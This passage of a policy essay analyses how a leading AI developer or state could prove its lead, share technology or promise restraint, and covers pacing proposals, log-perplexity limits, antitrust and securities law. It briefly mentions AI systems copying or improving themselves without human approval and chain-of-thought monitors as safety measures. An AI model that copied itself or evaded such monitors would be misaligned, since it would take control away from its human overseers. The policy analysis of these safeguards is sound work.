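If A shared nothing, B would get nothing by staying out, so it would race at every gap in the table. With a nine-month lead, A would then keep all its secrets but end up with 65 instead of 75.

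A might prefer to pay B in money, but B would have reason to refuse. If B stopped work for nine months while A carried on at full speed, the gap would grow to 18 months, and A would no longer need to pay. Shared technology can keep B close enough to resume racing if A breaks the deal. Stafford and Trager say this is why such bargains can work when a leader can't credibly promise payments. They also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

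Proving a nine-month lead helps A in the bargain, but if A proved an 18-month lead, B would see that A had little reason to keep sharing. A also has to share some of the knowledge it would otherwise try hardest not to leak.

It also matters which technology A shares. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share methods that stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided that the methods reveal nothing sensitive. A could share these at little risk, but they might not be valuable enough to persuade B to give up the race, or keep B close enough to rejoin it. Methods for training better models would do both, but B could use them in the research it had promised not to do. Civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power, which seems to me the main weakness of the comparison.

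### Whether the United States could show restraint

A leader could instead try to convince rivals that they will be safe if they lose. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to. They present this as one way to protect the United States from preventive action and don't claim it is the best.

In the earlier example of a possible war, B's government put its loss at 100 if it fell permanently into A's power and at 40 if it attacked first. It would attack if it thought the chance of falling into A's power was above 40%. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can give such power, a 60% chance that A will get it, and an 80% chance that A would abuse it. The product is 38%, so B does not attack.

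If A then proves its lead and B raises the 60% figure to 90%, the total rises to 58% and B attacks. To prevent this, A would have to lower B's estimate of the chance of abuse from 80% to below about 56%. A doesn't have to make B certain of its good intentions, which is why Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when rivals are unsure about American capabilities and aims. But a leader that proves its strength has to reassure its rivals more than one that leaves its strength in doubt.

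Patell and Guest acknowledge how hard this would be. They describe a "power shift" problem, in which a promise that binds the United States today may not bind it once it is far more powerful. They also describe a "type shift" problem, which arises because governments change and the people in them can change their minds.

These problems weaken most of the usual ways to make a promise believable. A president could promise restraint in public, but voters might not punish a successor for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what other countries thought. Spending money to show good faith wouldn't work either, because an aggressive leader would spend any amount that a peaceful one would. If avoiding a war is worth 50 to the peaceful leader, it is worth 50 to the aggressive leader plus whatever that leader hopes to gain by dominating everyone later.

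Patell and Guest have more hope for escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and rapid growth driven by AI might make even a sum that looks enormous today trivial.

The strongest option would be to make abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse requests reliably. A rival would also need to know that no secret models lacked the restriction, and that the restricted models wouldn't invent dangerous technology or help build unrestricted successors. Checking all this could expose how the models work.

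Patell and Guest conclude that several measures together might be enough, particularly if the rival expects to catch up eventually, because the promise would then have to last only until the rival caught up. Regular diplomacy could help by showing whether American aims were changing.

### What the pacing proposals ask a leader to show

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This resembles a conditional commitment, but an expectation isn't binding, and if every developer waits for the others, nobody slows down.

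Under such an arrangement, a leader would mainly have to prove to its rivals that it had stopped. Evidence of its lead would help only to decide which developers were close enough to the frontier to be included. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

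A leader that paused alone might stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. A mutual agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, which in one example is until month 18.9.

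The first step in Amodei's September essay is for a company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which it can do alone. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. The evaluators would check safety practices and training, so a leading company wouldn't have to prove its lead to anyone. The next steps are limits on the pace of progress, first among companies in democracies and then, if possible, with authoritarian governments.

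The form of the limit matters a lot to a laggard. If A and B both worked at half speed, B would need 18 months instead of nine to match what A can do today, so A's lead would double. If they instead agreed on a maximum capability, A would reach it and wait while B caught up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A rival that believed this would have good reason to ask which kind of limit he meant.

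In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing more generally. To comply with a speed limit, a leader would have to show how fast it was improving, not how far ahead it was. That would also be difficult, because METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was too imprecise for a regulator to use to enforce a limit.

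The evaluators would also have to be independent. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. B would probably give less weight to a favourable verdict from a firm with that much to lose.

Elon Musk supported pacing AI development but expected research to continue. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would make leads even harder for outsiders to judge.

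In the OpenAI essay that published the log-perplexity scores, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level, measured by log-perplexity and other tests, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought.

Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 0.70. A would need to prove only that none of its models scored below that, and could keep its exact scores secret. But proving this for one model wouldn't rule out a better one that A hadn't mentioned. A would also lose more from the limit than B would. If A reached it nine months before B and the new monitors took a year to develop, B would catch up before either could continue. A could still pull ahead through improvements that log-perplexity doesn't measure, so B would want the other tests to cover those.

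### Competition and securities law

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that companies that agree to slow down could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because a court could treat their agreement as a pact between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing protections for joint research cover these agreements only partly. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked in a September essay for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits.

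The risk of a lawsuit is real. In *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, Hetzscholdt (2026) describes a case filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

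Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet companies with specific concerns. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Earlier guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*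 (2026) were still debating whether companies needed special protection.

Exchanging evidence and agreeing how to act on it carry different legal risks for A and B. Mondaq advises companies to exchange as little competitively sensitive information as possible and to keep making their own decisions. A neutral evaluator that reported only whether A was at least six months ahead would fit the first part of this advice much better than an exchange of budgets and release plans. But if A and B then agreed to slow down, that agreement could be illegal even if they had told each other very little. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid much of this risk, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with each other.

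Securities law also complicates disclosure, and will continue to do so after Anthropic's quiet period ends. Investors can sue if a company leaves an important fact out of its share-sale documents, so a company that later publishes an impressive internal score may have to explain why the documents didn't include it. Telling only a rival in confidence can also be awkward, because the rival may be an investor. Microsoft, which trains its own models, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. An investor that learns an important secret about a company may be unable to trade that company's shares lawfully until the secret is public.

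Antitrust law wouldn't stop the American and Chinese governments from making their own bargain. But an American company might need the US government's permission under export controls before it could offer technology to a Chinese rival in return for restraint.
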